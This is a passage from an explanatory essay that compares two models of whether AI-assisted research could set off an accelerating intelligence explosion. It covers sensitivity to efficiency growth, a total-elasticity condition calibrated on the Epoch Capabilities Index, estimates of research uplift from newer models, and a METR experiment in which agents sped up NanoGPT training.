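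Given his figures, a policy that lowered efficiency returns by about 6% would bring them down to one and rule out an explosion in the model, no matter how fast capability improved.

### What better data on efficiency would resolve

Tadepalli also asks which input matters most for the result. He scores each draw 1 if an explosion occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Explosions occur in 49% of draws, so the variance of the score is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would make the result easier to predict. When the draws are sorted by efficiency growth, an explosion occurs in 0% of the slowest fifth, where the variance is therefore zero, and in 85% of the fastest fifth.

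The remaining variance, averaged over all possible rates, would be about 0.14, or 45% lower. The table gives the same calculation for each input on its own.

| Input | Central value | Range | Uncertainty resolved by learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency, per year | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research staff, per year | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Spread of task lengths (k) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
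| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Growth of the time horizon, per year | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | under 1% |

Learning the other five inputs together would resolve 24%. The remaining 31% depends on combinations of inputs. For example, a middling rate of efficiency growth leads to an explosion if the research staff grew slowly but not if it grew quickly.

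These percentages are only as reliable as the ranges they are based on. Efficiency growth matters most partly because its range is wide and its central value is close to the threshold. Tadepalli's range doesn't cover the full disagreement among his sources, so a more realistic range would probably raise the 45%. Experimental compute has no entry, so the table leaves out the uncertainty it adds.

### The condition on total elasticity

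The sum that Cunningham and colleagues compare with one, the total elasticity, adds up every route by which efficiency feeds back on itself. While AI does only part of the research, the main route has several links: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Multiplying the elasticities of the links gives the strength of the route, so progress accelerates on its own if

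(1 − β) + λ · e_R · e_C > 1

Here e_C is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, and e_R is the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability. Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

r · e_R · e_C > 1

The returns to software research, r, are therefore one of three factors. If AI did all the research and its labour grew in proportion to efficiency, e_R · e_C would equal one, and the condition would be the usual r > 1. While AI does only part of the research, e_R · e_C can be much smaller, and r then has to be larger to meet the condition.

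### The calibration on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. They need a value for each factor:

- **Returns to research.** They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that research inputs do too, so r = ln(3)/ln(3) = 1.
- **Effect of efficiency on capability.** Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.
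- **Effect of capability on research.** They have almost no evidence for this factor, so they calculate the value it would need to have.

That value is 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, so each index point has to raise research productivity by about 15%, measured as a log growth rate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

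To see how close current systems come, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. The newer model scores 16 points higher. At that earlier date, studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. That works out to

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9% per point. To meet the condition over the whole period, 16 points would have had to make research about 12 times as productive.

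The true figure is probably lower than 9%. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and the smaller gains in METR's survey would give only 2% to 4% per point. Engineers' work is also only one input to research, so if labour has a third of the weight, a 9% gain in labour productivity raises research effort by about 3%. The fourfold figure also comes from a report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the two parts of the calculation don't quite match.

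But 9% is an average over 16 points, and acceleration depends on the gain from the next point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and when Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, 2025 models made the better decision 50% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. If the gain per point had started at zero and risen steadily to produce the same fourfold total, the gain from the latest point would be about 17%, which is above the threshold. The data can't distinguish this case from a constant 9%.

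Their other estimate of the gain uses budgets and treats a more capable model as doing the work of more copies of a weaker one. They calculate from Villalobos and Atkinson's figures that one index point is worth 15% to 30% more copies. The effect on total research effort is that gain multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems. To raise total effort by 15%, a lab would have to spend at least half its research budget on running them. If a point is worth only 15% more copies, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. No lab publishes this share, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

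### How the returns to research move the threshold

The 15% requirement depends on r, because each index point needs to contribute less when returns are higher. The table holds the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5.

| Basis for the returns to research | r | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining progress at small scale, 1.5 times a year, with inputs tripling | 0.37 | 42% |
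| Ho and Whitfill's ratio for OpenAI | 0.96 | 16% |
| Cunningham and colleagues' assumption | 1 | 15% |
| Paper counts for language models, as Tadepalli reports them | 1.89 | 8% |
| Whole-process progress of 10 times a year, with inputs tripling | 2.1 | 7% |

The observed 9% would be enough if r were above about 1.8, so the conclusion that the loop is currently too weak depends on r being close to one, as well as on the doubtful uplift figures.

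The first row leaves out gains that depend on larger training runs, so it is relevant to a fixed stock of chips but probably too pessimistic for a large one. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this dependence on scale would also weaken their assumption that better algorithms raise the index as much as more compute does.

### Time horizons and the capabilities index as measures

The two papers use different measures of capability. A time horizon has natural units, but Tadepalli must assume a distribution of task lengths to connect it to hours of research work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares the horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kind of task in METR's benchmark but could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. METR also doesn't consider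 its current tasks suitable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, so recent growth is hard to measure.

The capabilities index covers a wider set of skills, but its points don't correspond to any amount of research. Ord warns more generally that the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. The choice of scale doesn't affect the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, because it cancels out. If each index point were half as large, a doubling of efficiency would add twice as many points, and each would need to contribute half as much to research.

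Both measures could still miss the ability to improve AI algorithms, which is what matters for the loop. An AI system could become very good at easily checked optimization problems without improving as much on the index, or it could gain many points on tests that have little to do with research.

### Whether the two kinds of progress add up

The papers also differ on whether one kind of progress can compensate for the other. In Tadepalli's model it can't, because the weaker of the two sets the long-run limit. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to treat inference efficiency as a second field of research with its own feedback loop, in which cheaper AI labour helps to improve training methods. The strengths of the two loops add, so together they can exceed the threshold even when the first alone is too weak.

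This difference comes partly from the time frame. Cunningham and colleagues describe the strength of the loop at one moment, so their estimate can't show whether acceleration would last. A bottleneck would appear later as a falling elasticity. Tadepalli fixes the elasticities and works out which constraint eventually dominates, which can't show whether acceleration has already begun. The two estimates also account for experimental compute differently. In the loop calculation, a shortage of experiments would lower the research gain from each index point, so a direct measurement of that gain would already include the effect of the shortage.

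The evidence on the second loop is discouraging for now. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared the results with the cost of human work, which contributors put at roughly $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Cunningham and colleagues interpret the agents' cost curve, which comes from a single run, as a sign that extra spending on AI labour soon stops producing better algorithms. If that holds generally, cheaper AI labour would add little to the loop until the agents became more capable.
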